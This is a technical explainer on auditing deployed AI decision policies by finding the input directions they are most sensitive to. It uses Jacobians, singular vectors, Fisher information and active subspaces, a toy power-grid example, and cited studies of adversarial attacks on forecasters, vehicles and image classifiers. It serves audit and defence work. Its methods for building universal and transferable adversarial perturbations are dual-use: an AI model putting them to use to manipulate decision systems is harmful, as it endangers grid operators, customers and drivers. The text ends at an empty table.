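# Auditing a deployed AI policy by finding the input directions it is most sensitive to

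## What it means for a deployed policy to be sensitive to an input direction

A deployed AI policy is a computer system that turns data about the world into decisions that someone acts on, such as how much electricity to generate tomorrow, whom to lend to, or when a car should brake. In most such systems, a learned model turns the data into a prediction or a score, and a rule or an optimiser turns that output into a decision. Sensitivity analysis studies how much a result changes when its inputs change a little. An auditor, meaning anyone who has to judge the policy before or during its use, can use it to compute which small changes in the data would move the decision or its cost the most.

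Engineers and operations researchers have long studied sensitivity by asking how much a design or an optimal plan changes when a load, price or capacity differs from its assumed value. Machine learning researchers came to the same question by studying how models fail. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces that work to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li and to 2004 studies of spam filters. Around 2013, two groups independently used gradients to find adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ slightly from ordinary ones and cause a model to make mistakes. Researchers had already ranked neural networks' inputs by their derivatives; *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars* (Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues, 2024) cites studies of this kind from 2003.

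### The policy as one function

Given a list of inputs x, a learned model f outputs f(x), and a decision rule s turns that output into a decision, s(f(x)). The decision has a consequence, usually a cost. The composed system is the model and the rule treated as one function from input to decision. *E2E-AT* (Xu, Wang and Teng, 2024) describes a composed system in power systems that consists of a forecaster, one or more constrained optimisation problems that use the forecast, and a function that scores the outcome. The optimisers also have parameters that no model predicts, such as the electrical properties of a transmission line, and these can be wrong too.

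A small invented power system shows why the composition matters. An operator schedules one hour of generation for two neighbouring regions. The forecaster takes in a temperature reading for each region, and x1 and x2 are the errors in those readings, in degrees. The forecast demands, in megawatts (MW), are

d1 = 40 + 3x1  and  d2 = 55 + x2.

Region 1 has a 150 MW plant that produces at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Region 2 has a 20 MW plant that produces at $100 per MWh, and a line that can bring in at most 50 MW from region 1. The scheduler meets both demand forecasts at the lowest cost. With no temperature errors, it fills the line and runs region 2's own plant for the remaining 5 MW of that region's demand. Region 1's plant then produces 90 MW, 40 for its own region and 50 for region 2, and the planned cost is 90 × $20 + 5 × $100 = $2,300 an hour.

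| Change in input | Change in forecast | Change in schedule | Change in planned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 up one degree | region 1 up 3 MW | cheap plant up 3 MW | $60 an hour |
| x2 up one degree | region 2 up 1 MW | expensive plant up 1 MW | $100 an hour |

Planned cost is more sensitive to x2 than to x1, even though the forecaster reacts three times as strongly to x1. This is because the cheap plant has plenty of spare capacity to cover region 1's extra demand, while the line into region 2 is already full. An auditor who tested only the forecaster would wrongly rank region 1's thermometer first.

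### Derivatives and the chain rule

The derivative of an output with respect to an input is the change in the output per unit change in the input, when the input changes by a very small amount. A system with several inputs and outputs has one derivative for each input-output pair. The Jacobian is the matrix of these derivatives, with a row for each output and a column for each input. The forecaster's Jacobian in the example has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). When the output is a single number, such as a cost, the Jacobian has only one row, and this list of derivatives is called the gradient.

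By the chain rule, the Jacobian of s(f(x)) is the Jacobian of s at f(x) multiplied by the Jacobian of f at x. The same multiplication works for the cost. Planned cost rises by $20 for each extra MW of demand in region 1 and by $100 for each extra MW in region 2 (economists call these rates shadow prices). Multiplying (20, 100) by the forecaster's Jacobian gives (60, 100), the last column of the table. Small temperature errors x1 and x2 therefore add about 60x1 + 100x2 dollars to the planned cost.

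Neither factor gives this ranking by itself, because a model may respond strongly to an input whose effect the optimiser can absorb with almost no loss, or weakly to one whose effect falls where the optimiser has no slack. The product also requires both factors to be differentiable at the point in question, and real decision rules often aren't. A rule with a threshold has a derivative of zero almost everywhere and a jump at the threshold.

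### The size of a change

"Most sensitive" is defined only once the auditor chooses a limit on the size of the input change and a norm to measure that size. A norm assigns one size to a whole list of changes, and the most sensitive direction depends on the norm. Suppose the limit in the example is one degree.

- If it applies to each reading separately (the maximum norm), the worst case raises both readings by a degree and adds $160.
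- If it applies to the straight-line length of the change (the Euclidean norm), the worst case puts about 0.51 degrees on x1 and 0.86 on x2, in the ratio 60 to 100, and adds about $117.
- If the two changes may only add up to one degree, all of it goes on x2 and adds $100.

The perturbation budget is the set of changes an audit allows, defined by a size limit, a norm, and the inputs that may be altered. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, tie the choice of norm to the checks an operator runs on incoming data, since one check may catch many altered entries while another catches a single large deviation. A change of one unit isn't comparable between an input in degrees and one in megawatts, which is why Xu and colleagues rescale their weather inputs to run from 0 to 1 before allowing changes of 0.01 to 0.03.

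A sensitive direction is a pattern of input changes that moves the chosen outcome far more than a random pattern of the same size. With only two inputs, the difference is limited. A one-degree change in a random direction moves the planned cost by $74 on average, compared with $117 in the worst direction. With thousands of inputs, the difference can be very large, because nearly all of a random change lies in directions that have little effect on the outcome.

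### Four quantities to track

An auditor could measure how much a change in the input changes the prediction f(x), the decision s(f(x)), the planned cost, the true cost, or the regret. Planned cost is what the decision would cost if the prediction were right. True cost is what the decision costs at the actual demand or price. Regret is the true cost minus the cost of the best decision in hindsight.

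A small prediction error can change a decision that a much larger error would leave the same. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023), a survey of systems that predict and then optimise, gives the example of choosing between two items worth 2.5 and 3 when only one fits in the bag. A forecast of 2.5 and 9 is very inaccurate but harmless, because the second item still wins. A forecast of 2.8 and 2.7 is off by only 0.3 on each item, but it leads to the wrong choice, with a regret (lost value) of 0.5. Whether an error changes the decision depends on the margin, the distance between the present decision and the point where it changes. The effect is large enough to matter in practice. *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization* (Donti, Amos and Kolter, 2017) compares a forecaster trained for accuracy with one trained directly on the cost of the generator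 schedules it led to. The second forecaster's schedules cost 38.6% less than those of the most accurate forecaster.

Planned and true cost can move in opposite directions. Suppose x2 is minus one degree. The forecast for region 2 drops to 54 MW, the scheduler schedules 4 MW from the expensive local plant, and the planned cost falls to $2,200. Real demand is still 55 MW and the line is full, so 1 MW goes unserved if that plant cannot raise its output within the hour. At an assumed penalty of $1,000 per unserved MWh, the true cost is $3,200 and the regret is $900. The same error in region 1 leaves a shortfall of 3 MW. The regret is zero if the cheap plant can make that up at once, but $2,940 if it cannot, which would make x1 the more dangerous input. The ranking by true cost therefore depends on what the operator can still correct on the day, which an examination of the forecaster alone would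 not reveal.

Chen and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment on Swiss demand data with seven simulated generators. Temperature changes of at most 4°F raised the error of three neural forecasters from about 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%. Forecasts that were too high made the system more expensive to run, at first mostly through needless start-ups. When forecasts were too low, too few generators were on, and the simulated operator had to cut off some customers on 27% to 31% of the days in a ten-week test. The percentages are illustrative, because the forecasters date from 2019 and the simulation left out transmission limits. The difference between the effects of high and low forecasts should hold for any operator who must decide in advance which plants to run.

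The choice of quantity to measure can reverse an audit's findings, and the most direct evidence comes from industrial scheduling. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, trained a network to forecast German electricity prices and passed the forecasts to an optimiser that shifts a factory's production into cheap hours. They altered the network's inputs in two ways. The first pushed the forecast as far as possible from its normal value, and the second pushed it toward a mirror image of the day's price curve, so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first caused two to three times as much forecast error as the second, but the second did more economic harm. At the largest changes, the second wiped out the savings of the most flexible factories, while the first still left a clear saving.

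The first kind of change had little effect on the optimiser's schedule because it mostly moved the whole price curve up or down. The factory must make a fixed amount each day, so adding the same sum to every hour's price adds the same sum to the cost of every possible schedule, and the cheapest schedule stays the cheapest. Such a shift changes the prediction and the planned cost a great deal but doesn't change the schedule or the true cost. Planned cost, like forecast error, is therefore an unreliable proxy for true cost. The study covers one test month and one forecaster, and its more harmful change was a hand-made heuristic. It shows that ranking changes by forecast error can put the less harmful one first, but it does not test whether using the gradient of the composed system would have found an even more harmful change.

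Security research on self-driving cars has found the same gap. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) counts an attack as system-level only if the model's error causes a failure of the vehicle. *SoK* (2022), a review of the field, found that 74.6% of the works it covered tested only components, even though an attack with a success rate of up to 98% against an object detector can fail to disturb the downstream tracking software. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that none of the representative earlier attacks had any system-level effect in closed-loop driving tests, where the car's own movement changes what its cameras record next.

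In other designs, a model's errors do affect how the car drives. Gibson and colleagues studied two models that predict where nearby vehicles will go, and found that they were sensitive almost entirely to the most recent position and velocity. In one recorded scene, they set the latest velocity values to zero and passed the prediction to a simple planner, which brought the following car from 17.6 metres per second to an abrupt stop. This is only one scene with a generic planner, but it shows that downstream software does not always compensate for a model's mistakes.

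### Fragility and manipulability

A policy's sensitivity to an input direction can lead to harm through noise, such as sensor drift, a late reading or an ordinary forecast error, which is called fragility, or through someone who controls an input, which is called manipulability. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) divides robustness in the same way. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets EU law as covering the two under separate requirements.

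The auditor uses the same derivatives to assess fragility and manipulability, but has to weight them differently. Suppose region 1's thermometer is typically off by two degrees and region 2's by half a degree. Noise in x1 then shifts the planned cost by about $120 and noise in x2 by about $50, so the system is fragile mainly to errors in x1. Someone who could alter either reading by one degree would still shift the cost more by altering x2. The auditor therefore needs error statistics for each input to assess fragility, and a list of who can alter each input to assess manipulability.

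Noise tests are a poor measure of the second kind of harm. Xu and colleagues varied the electrical properties of the lines in a test grid by up to 15%. Random variation raised the average cost from 201.6 to 655.5 in their units, while a deliberate search for the worst variation within the same limits raised it to 3,468.4. Line properties drift by themselves, so either increase could happen without an attacker.

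Someone several steps removed from a policy may control one of its inputs. Chen and colleagues point out that load forecasters mostly get their temperature data from outside weather services. Those services may rely on AI models, and *Forecasting Fails* (2025) shows that small changes to such a model's initial conditions, even to temperature alone, can steer its forecast.

The people who control a policy's inputs are often the people it makes decisions about. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran a field experiment with 1,557 participants in Kenya, using an app that recorded how they used their phones and paid some of them when their phone use resembled, for example, a high earner's. Some behaviours were much easier to fake than others. Participants changed their outgoing messages and calls more readily than their incoming ones, and texts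 more readily than calls. Telling participants how the decision rule worked cut the performance of standard models by about 23% on average, compared with about 8% for a model that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to fake.

When the concern is manipulation, this suggests measuring the perturbation budget in effort. Suppose changing region 2's temperature takes twice as much effort per degree as changing region 1's. One unit of effort then adds $60 to the plan through x1 and $50 through x2, so the order of the two inputs flips again.

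### Access

How much of this an auditor can compute depends on their access to the system. White-box access includes the system's weights and derivatives, while black-box access is limited to inputs and outputs. NIST defines these terms by what an attacker knows, and says the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines them from the auditor's perspective and adds intermediate levels, including one that lets an auditor run any computation on a model without being able to copy its weights. Methods that use gradients need at least this level of access.

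An auditor with only black-box access can approximate the gradient by nudging one input up, then down, and dividing the difference in output by the distance between the two input values. This takes two queries per input at each operating point, so the two thermometers require four queries and a system with a thousand inputs requires 2,000. Chen and colleagues found that using estimates of this kind damaged a forecaster about as much as using its true gradients.

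An auditor may also have different access to the two halves of a policy, for example if the forecaster was bought from a vendor and the scheduler was written in-house. Casper and colleagues object that black-box access hides which subsystems a system contains. Querying the whole two-region system would give the correct figure of $100 per degree for x2, but would not show that a full transmission line is the cause. White-box access to the forecaster alone would give its exact Jacobian, which produces the wrong ranking.

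## Jacobians and singular vectors: the directions of greatest local change

An auditor who can differentiate a whole composed system still has to find the pattern of input changes that moves it most. If the outcome is a single number, that pattern is the gradient, which in the two-region power system changes the two thermometer readings in the ratio 60 to 100. Most systems have many outputs, such as the level of every generator in every hour, and each output has its own gradient. The singular vectors of the Jacobian show which input change has the largest combined effect on the outputs.

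### The most stretched direction

Let J be the Jacobian at one input, and let v be a vector of input changes with length 1. A small step of size t along v changes the output by about t × Jv, so the auditor wants the v that makes Jv longest. The squared length of Jv is vᵀJᵀJv, where ᵀ marks the transpose (rows and columns swapped). Because JᵀJ is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …, which are directions that the matrix rescales without turning. Their eigenvalues are never negative, and the square roots of those eigenvalues, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, are the singular values of J. The eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of J.

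Any v of length 1 is a mixture c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, with squared weights that add up to 1. For that mixture,

|Jv|² = σ₁²c₁² + σ₂²c₂² + …

This is a weighted average of the squared singular values, so it can't exceed the largest, σ₁², which it reaches when all the weight is on v₁. The first right singular vector, v₁, is therefore the most sensitive direction at this input, and σ₁ is the change in output per unit of change along it. The forecaster in the power example has singular values 3 and 1, and its most sensitive direction is x1 alone. The Jacobian of the planned cost has one row, (60, 100), so it has only one non-zero singular value, about 117.

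The same formula gives the effect of a random change. A random direction in n dimensions spreads its weight evenly on average, so the average of |Jv|² is the sum of the squared singular values divided by n. This average can be tiny, because trained networks tend to have few large singular values. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 3,072 numbers each, typically has only 10 to 15 singular values clearly above zero. If 12 were equal and the rest were zero, a random change would typically move the network's internal representation only a sixteenth as far as a change of the same size along one of those 12 directions. *JIVE* (2026) describes the same pattern in image generators, where random changes to the input noise generally don't alter the final picture much but changes along the top singular directions do.

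An auditor can't get σ₁ for a whole system by multiplying the largest singular values of its parts. In the power example, the forecaster's largest singular value is 3. The gradient of planned cost with respect to demand is (20, 100), so its largest singular value is about 102. The product is 306, but the system's true σ₁ is 117. The product is right only if the first part's largest output change is in the direction to which the second part is most sensitive. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) makes this point about the layers of a neural network, whose top directions generally don't line up.

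Small singular values inside a system can matter too. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) altered the images given to three models that describe images in words. The changes moved the models' internal representations toward directions that certain layers nearly erase. This degraded the descriptions more than six existing attacks did, although the advantage was small for one of the models. A layer can therefore do harm by losing information as well as by amplifying a disturbance. Both change the final output, which is a reason to examine the system from end to end.

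### Power iteration

To find v₁ by power iteration, the auditor starts with any vector, multiplies it by J and then by Jᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. For example, J = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] has singular values 3 and 1, and JᵀJ = [[5, 4], [4, 5]]. The auditor could start from (1, 0).

| Round | After multiplying by JᵀJ | Rescaled to length 1 | Length of Jv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (1, 0) | 2.236 |
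| 1 | (5, 4) | (0.781, 0.625) | 2.984 |
| 2 | (41, 40) | (0.716, 0.698) | 2.9998 |
| 3 | (365, 364) | (0.708, 0.706) | 3.0000 |

The second column leaves out the rescaling in earlier rounds, which affects only the length. The vector approaches (0.707, 0.707), an equal change in both inputs, and the length of Jv approaches 3. This happens because (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). Each round, JᵀJ multiplies the (1, 1) part by 9 and the (1, −1) part by 1, so the (1, −1) part shrinks ninefold relative to the (1, 1) part.

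In general, the unwanted part is multiplied by (σ₂/σ₁)² each round. If the top two singular values are nearly equal, the direction takes many rounds to settle, but the auditor loses little by stopping early because both directions move the output about equally. A vector that starts at exactly (1, −1) would stay on that line, so auditors start from a random vector. To find v₂, they repeat the procedure, removing any component along v₁ in each round.

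The result is a line with no preferred sign, because Jv and J(−v) have the same length. But the sign can matter a great deal. In the power example, a reading one degree too low in region 2 left customers without power, while one a degree too high would only have wasted some generation. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, choose the sign by testing whether the step raises the model's loss (its training error) and reversing the step if it doesn't.

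### Products without the matrix

J is often too large to store. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) gives the example of an early layer in an image classifier, whose Jacobian for a batch of 64 photographs would take up about 30 terabytes. But power iteration needs only the products Jv and Jᵀu, and automatic differentiation computes both without forming J.

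Automatic differentiation software applies the chain rule to each elementary step of a program. In forward mode, it starts with a change v at the input, computes how each step transforms that change, and ends with Jv. In reverse mode, it starts with a list of weights u on the outputs, works backwards, and ends with Jᵀu, the gradient of the weighted sum uᵀf(x). Reverse mode also computes the gradients used to train neural networks. Either product takes only a few times as much computation as one ordinary run of the model, whatever the size of J.

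Khrulkov and Oseledets computed both products, Jv and Jᵀu, using only reverse-mode differentiation. To get Jv, they computed Jᵀu, took its inner product with v, and differentiated the result with respect to u. Since the inner product equals uᵀJv, its gradient is Jv. One round of their method took about 0.06 seconds per image on a graphics processor of the time.

The same method works for a system that combines a model with a decision rule, as long as every step has a derivative. Forward mode computes Jv by carrying v through the model and then the decision rule, and reverse mode computes Jᵀu by carrying u back through the decision rule and then the model. With black-box access, an auditor can approximate Jv from two queries, at x + hv and x − hv for a small h, but approximating Jᵀu takes a pair of queries for each input coordinate.

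Some networks don't even require differentiation. Johnson and Rim study networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, such a network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. Switching one unit adds a term to that matrix that acts on only one input direction, which the auditor can work out from the weights and the list of active units. Johnson and Rim combine such directions into a subspace (a set of directions and all their mixtures) with at most one dimension for each hidden layer.

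Johnson and Rim tested it on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Attacks succeeded on 28.0% of images. Removing the part of each attack's change that lay in the subspace lowered the rate to 9.2%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same dimension lowered it only to 25.4%. Most of the attacks' success therefore came from a handful of directions that an auditor could have computed beforehand. The result holds only for very small changes, because larger ones switch many units at once, and Johnson and Rim make no claim about larger images.

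### Other norms

The singular vectors so far use the Euclidean norm for both input and output. Khrulkov and Oseledets wanted to limit the change to each pixel separately, which requires the maximum norm on the input. They use a more general definition, in which the (p, q)-singular vector of J is the v with p-norm 1 that maximises the q-norm of Jv. The p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. The three norms in the power example are p = 1 (the sum), p = 2 (Euclidean) and the limit p = ∞ (the maximum).

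Their generalised power method, which they took from a 1974 paper by David Boyd, repeats four steps:

1. Compute Jv.
2. Replace each entry y of the result by sign(y)|y|^(q−1).
3. Multiply by Jᵀ.
4. Replace each entry z by sign(z)|z|^(p′−1), where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1, and rescale to p-norm 1.

With p = q = 2, the second step changes nothing and the fourth only rescales, so the method is ordinary power iteration. With p = ∞, p′ is 1 and the fourth step keeps only the sign of each entry, so every input moves up or down by its full allowance. When the output is a single number, the method then takes one round and gives the sign of the gradient. Khrulkov and Oseledets point out that this is the fast gradient sign method, one of the earliest ways to construct adversarial examples.

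Outside the Euclidean case, the method can stop at a direction that is not the most sensitive one. Take the same J as before, with p = ∞ and q = 2, and start from (1, −0.9). Multiplying by JᵀJ gives (1.4, −0.5). The fourth step then takes the signs and gives (1, −1), as does every later round. The length of Jv is 1.4 there, but 4.2 at (1, 1), which has the same maximum norm. Ordinary power iteration from the same start would have converged to the direction of (1, 1), because the small (1, 1) component would have grown ninefold per round. Taking signs removes that component. An auditor who uses the maximum norm should therefore run the method from several starts and keep the best result.

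### Units and outputs

A singular vector also depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose the power company records region 1's temperature in Fahrenheit and region 2's in Celsius. A Fahrenheit degree is smaller, so the gradient becomes (33, 100) instead of (60, 100). The worst change of Euclidean length 1 now changes x1 by 0.32°F, or 0.18°C, compared with 0.51°C before. The audit now makes region 1's thermometer look less important, even though the system hasn't changed.

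The remedy is to rescale each input first, for example by its allowed change, its typical error or the effort needed to alter it. Because errors in neighbouring thermometers also tend to occur together, the auditor can measure the size of a change δ by δᵀMδ, where M is the inverse of the errors' covariance matrix, and solve JᵀJv = λMv for the largest λ. Under this measure, a combination of errors counts as a larger change the more rarely it occurs.

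The choice of output matters at least as much. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) examines models that predict the responses of many small brain regions to an image. The top singular vector gives the largest total change across all the regions, but one region's response changes most along its own gradient, which may point in a different direction. Similarly, the input change that most disturbs a whole generation schedule may not be the one that most disturbs its most critical generator. The paper uses these directions to probe local sensitivity and warns against reading them as predictions of how strong an attack will be.

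The input direction that increases a model's error fastest can also differ from v₁, the direction that changes its output most. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) analyses neural operators, which are networks used in place of solvers for physical equations. If a model's current error is e, the gradient of half its squared error is Jᵀe. This gradient points along v₁ only if the error lies mainly in the output direction that v₁ produces.

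For an extreme case, take J = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and a present error e = (1, −1). The gradient of the squared error then points along Jᵀe = (1, −1), the direction that J stretches least. A very small step along the top singular vector, (1, 1), barely changes the size of the error, because it adds an error at right angles to the existing one. A step of size t along (1, −1) adds 2.83t + t² to the squared error, while a step along (1, 1) adds 9t². The gradient direction therefore increases the error more for steps up to about 0.35, and the singular vector does so for larger steps. If the forecast is perfect, the gradient is zero and only the singular vector is informative. An auditor who cares about error should compute both directions and try each at the full perturbation budget.

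### Probability outputs and the Fisher form

Many models output probabilities, and the Euclidean norm is a doubtful measure of change in probabilities. A rise from 1% to 2% has the same Euclidean length as a rise from 50% to 51%, although the first doubles the chance of an event and the second hardly changes it. A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p by summing pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the possible outcomes. Zhao and colleagues looked for the small input change u that maximizes this divergence.

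The problem turns out to be another eigenvector problem. Let J be the Jacobian of the probabilities and d = Ju the change in them. Each term of the divergence is −pᵢ log(1 + dᵢ/pᵢ), which for small changes is about −dᵢ + dᵢ²/(2pᵢ). The dᵢ add up to zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. What remains is half the sum of dᵢ²/pᵢ, or

divergence ≈ ½ uᵀGu, with G = Jᵀ diag(1/p) J,

where diag(1/p) is the matrix with the values 1/pᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. G is called the Fisher information matrix, and its top eigenvector is the direction in which the predicted distribution changes fastest. G differs from JᵀJ only in dividing each squared change by the probability of the outcome. With two outcomes, a shift of a tenth of a percentage point counts about 25 times as much at a probability of 1% as at 50%.

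Whether that weighting suits an audit depends on the decision rule. It makes sense for a system that raises an alarm when a rare fault becomes slightly less rare. A lender that approves every applicant with a repayment probability above 50% is most exposed to small shifts near 50%, but the Fisher form gives shifts there the least weight. Swapping p and q also changes the divergence, and the formula is only a local approximation, as *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations* (2022) points out.

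G takes little computation to analyse when there are few classes. It equals the sum of pᵢgᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient of log pᵢ, so with K classes it has at most K non-zero eigenvalues. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses this to get the top eigenvector from a K-by-K matrix. For CIFAR-10, that matrix is 10 by 10, while G has more than nine million entries. Zhao and colleagues used power iteration, which took 0.3 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.5 seconds for a full decomposition. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a full decomposition was infeasible and power iteration took 48 seconds. Sampling some of the classes instead of summing over all of them cut this to about 3 seconds.

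*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes the largest eigenvalue of G, averaged over a set of inputs, as a measure of fragility that doesn't depend on any particular attack. The paper compares this measure with two standard attacks on four CIFAR-10 image classifiers. The attacks are Carlini-Wagner and projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the total change to the input within a fixed limit.

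| Classifier | Average largest eigenvalue | Carlini–Wagner success | Projected gradient success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

The eigenvalue and the Carlini–Wagner attack agree on the most and least fragile classifiers but rank the middle two in opposite order. ViT-B-16 is the most fragile under projected gradient descent, but the eigenvalue ranks it third. Zhang and colleagues set those results aside because training had used a different attack, but an auditor can't assume that a real attacker will use the one in the training data. They also ranked the classifiers using the largest singular values of each design's layers. This ranking placed VGG16 as the second most fragile, although it was the most robust of the four by every measurement, which fits the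 earlier warning about multiplying parts.

The measure worked less well for comparing data sets. For ResNet18, medical images had by far the highest average eigenvalue (5.95, against 1.11 for ImageNet and 0.73 for CIFAR-100), but the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded least often on them (37% of images, against 95% for ImageNet and 62% for CIFAR-100).

A likely reason is that the Fisher form does not account for the margin. Consider two classifiers with one input x, which predict "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and 1/(1 + e^(−10x)). Both predict "yes" at x = 1 and switch at x = 0. The Fisher value is p(1 − p) times the squared slope of the exponent, which is 0.197 for the first and 0.0045 for the second. The second looks about 43 times more stable only because it is more confident. An auditor who wants to know how easily a decision flips should also check the distance to the threshold.

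Random probing can greatly underestimate a model's sensitivity. For the black-box version of the measure, Zhang and colleagues tried random directions and kept the largest response. This gave 0.0056 on the medical images, where the white-box value was 5.95, and 0.0032 on CIFAR-100, where it was 0.73. The medical images still had the higher value, but the two results were too low by factors of roughly 1,000 and 200. The white-box calculation for ResNet18 took about three times as long as a projected gradient descent attack, but it has the advantage of giving the auditor a direction to inspect.

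### One direction for many inputs

A Jacobian describes a single operating point, but a miscalibrated sensor affects every decision a policy makes until someone notices, as does a change an attacker makes once and leaves in place. The auditor therefore also needs the direction with the largest average effect across operating points.

For a single outcome c, the average squared change per unit step along v is vᵀCv, where C is the average over inputs of the gradient times its transpose (the gradient second-moment matrix). By the same argument as for JᵀJ, the top eigenvector of C is the most sensitive direction on average. Averaging the gradients themselves wouldn't work, because gradients that point in opposite directions at different inputs would cancel.

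Suppose the line between the two regions is full in half of all hours. In the uncongested hours, the cheap plant covers extra demand in both regions, so the gradient of planned cost is (60, 20) instead of (60, 100). Averaging the outer products of the two gradients gives C = [[3600, 3600], [3600, 5200]], with eigenvalues of about 8,088 and 712. The top eigenvector is (0.63, 0.78), which differs from the worst direction in either kind of hour. A one-degree change along it adds about $116 in a congested hour and $53 in an uncongested one. The square roots of the eigenvalues, $90 and $27, are the typical effects of a one-degree change along the corresponding eigenvectors.

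When the outcome has several parts, the auditor can stack the Jacobians from many inputs vertically and take the top singular vector of the resulting matrix. With a single outcome, each Jacobian is one row, so this gives the same direction as the top eigenvector of C. The same eigenproblem arises for game-playing agents, where the inputs are the states they pass through.

Engineers call the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors of C the active subspace, and have long used it to simplify computationally demanding simulations. *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* (2014) looks for a large gap between neighbouring eigenvalues to decide which directions can be ignored. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014) gives error bounds for a subspace estimated from a random sample of inputs. The bounds depend on the eigenvalue gap and grow when the gradients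 are approximate, as they are with black-box access.

An auditor can use the gap between the top two eigenvalues to judge how far to trust a reported direction. A different sample of hours would give nearly the same top eigenvector when the eigenvalues are 8,088 and 712, but might give a very different one if they were 5,000 and 4,900. In the second case, naming a single worst direction would be misleading. The auditor should instead report the plane that the two eigenvectors span, since any direction in it has nearly the same effect. To judge whether the effect is large enough to worry about, the auditor needs the absolute size of the eigenvalues.

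These directions can't be found from the data alone. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, compare C with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Their example is the function x₁ − x₂ − 1, with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The leading component of the data is (1, 1), and moving along it doesn't change the function's value. The top eigenvector of C is (1, −1), the direction in which the function changes fastest. A monitor that tracks only the directions in which inputs vary most could miss the input changes that most affect the policy's output.

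### Universal perturbations in image classifiers

Most evidence on sensitive directions shared across inputs comes from image classifiers. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) that one fixed pattern, too faint for most people to notice, can change a classifier's answer on most photographs. They built the pattern image by image, each time adding the smallest change that would alter the answer and then trimming the total to stay within a size limit. They used the term "fooling rate" for the share of images whose label changed.

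To explain why one pattern works on so many images, they computed the shortest change that would alter each image's label. These changes lay mostly in a space of few dimensions. They tested three patterns on the network CaffeNet, each with a Euclidean length about 4% of an average image's. A random pattern fooled the network on 10% of images, a random pattern from within the leading 100 dimensions on 38%, and the optimised pattern on 85%.

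Finding one pattern also doesn't identify all the others. Different runs produced effective patterns that were nearly at right angles to each other. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on images altered with ten such patterns, the fooling rate of a newly computed pattern fell only from 93.7% to 76.2%. After a second round of retraining, it was 80.0%.

Khrulkov and Oseledets replaced the image-by-image search with a single singular vector. They stacked the Jacobians of one hidden layer for 64 photographs, computed the top (∞, 10)-singular vector, and scaled it into a pattern that changed no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the best patterns fooled three networks on 44% to 60% of images. A pattern computed from only 16 photographs still fooled one network on 56% of images. The patterns also worked on other networks. One computed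 on VGG-19 fooled the related VGG-16 on 60% of images, compared with 52% for VGG-16's own pattern. Someone with access to a similar model might therefore be able to find such patterns without access to the deployed one.

The study is now history as far as the networks go, but one of its findings still bears on audits. A higher singular value in a layer didn't reliably mean a higher fooling rate:

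| Layer of VGG-19 | Singular value | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| block2_pool | 785 | 60% |
| block3_conv1 | 1,275 | 33% |
| block3_conv2 | 1,601 | 50% |
| block3_conv3 | 3,064 | 52% |

The layer with the smallest singular value gave the most effective pattern. One reason may be that each layer's output has its own scale, so a larger singular value doesn't mean a larger effect on the final label. Singular values matched fooling rates somewhat better across whole networks, since ResNet50 had much smaller singular values than the two VGG networks and the lowest maximum fooling rate. Khrulkov and Oseledets had hoped the singular value could measure robustness. Their own table suggests that it shouldn't be used this way for hidden layers, and that an auditor should differentiate the decision or its loss instead.

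Cui and colleagues did work with the final outcome, using the gradient second-moment matrix of the model's loss. They computed its top eigenvector and tried a step in both directions along it. They kept the step that fooled the model on more images, recomputed the matrix at the altered images, and repeated. With patterns of Euclidean length 10, computed from a few hundred images or fewer, they got these fooling rates on new images:

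| Data set | Cui and colleagues | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
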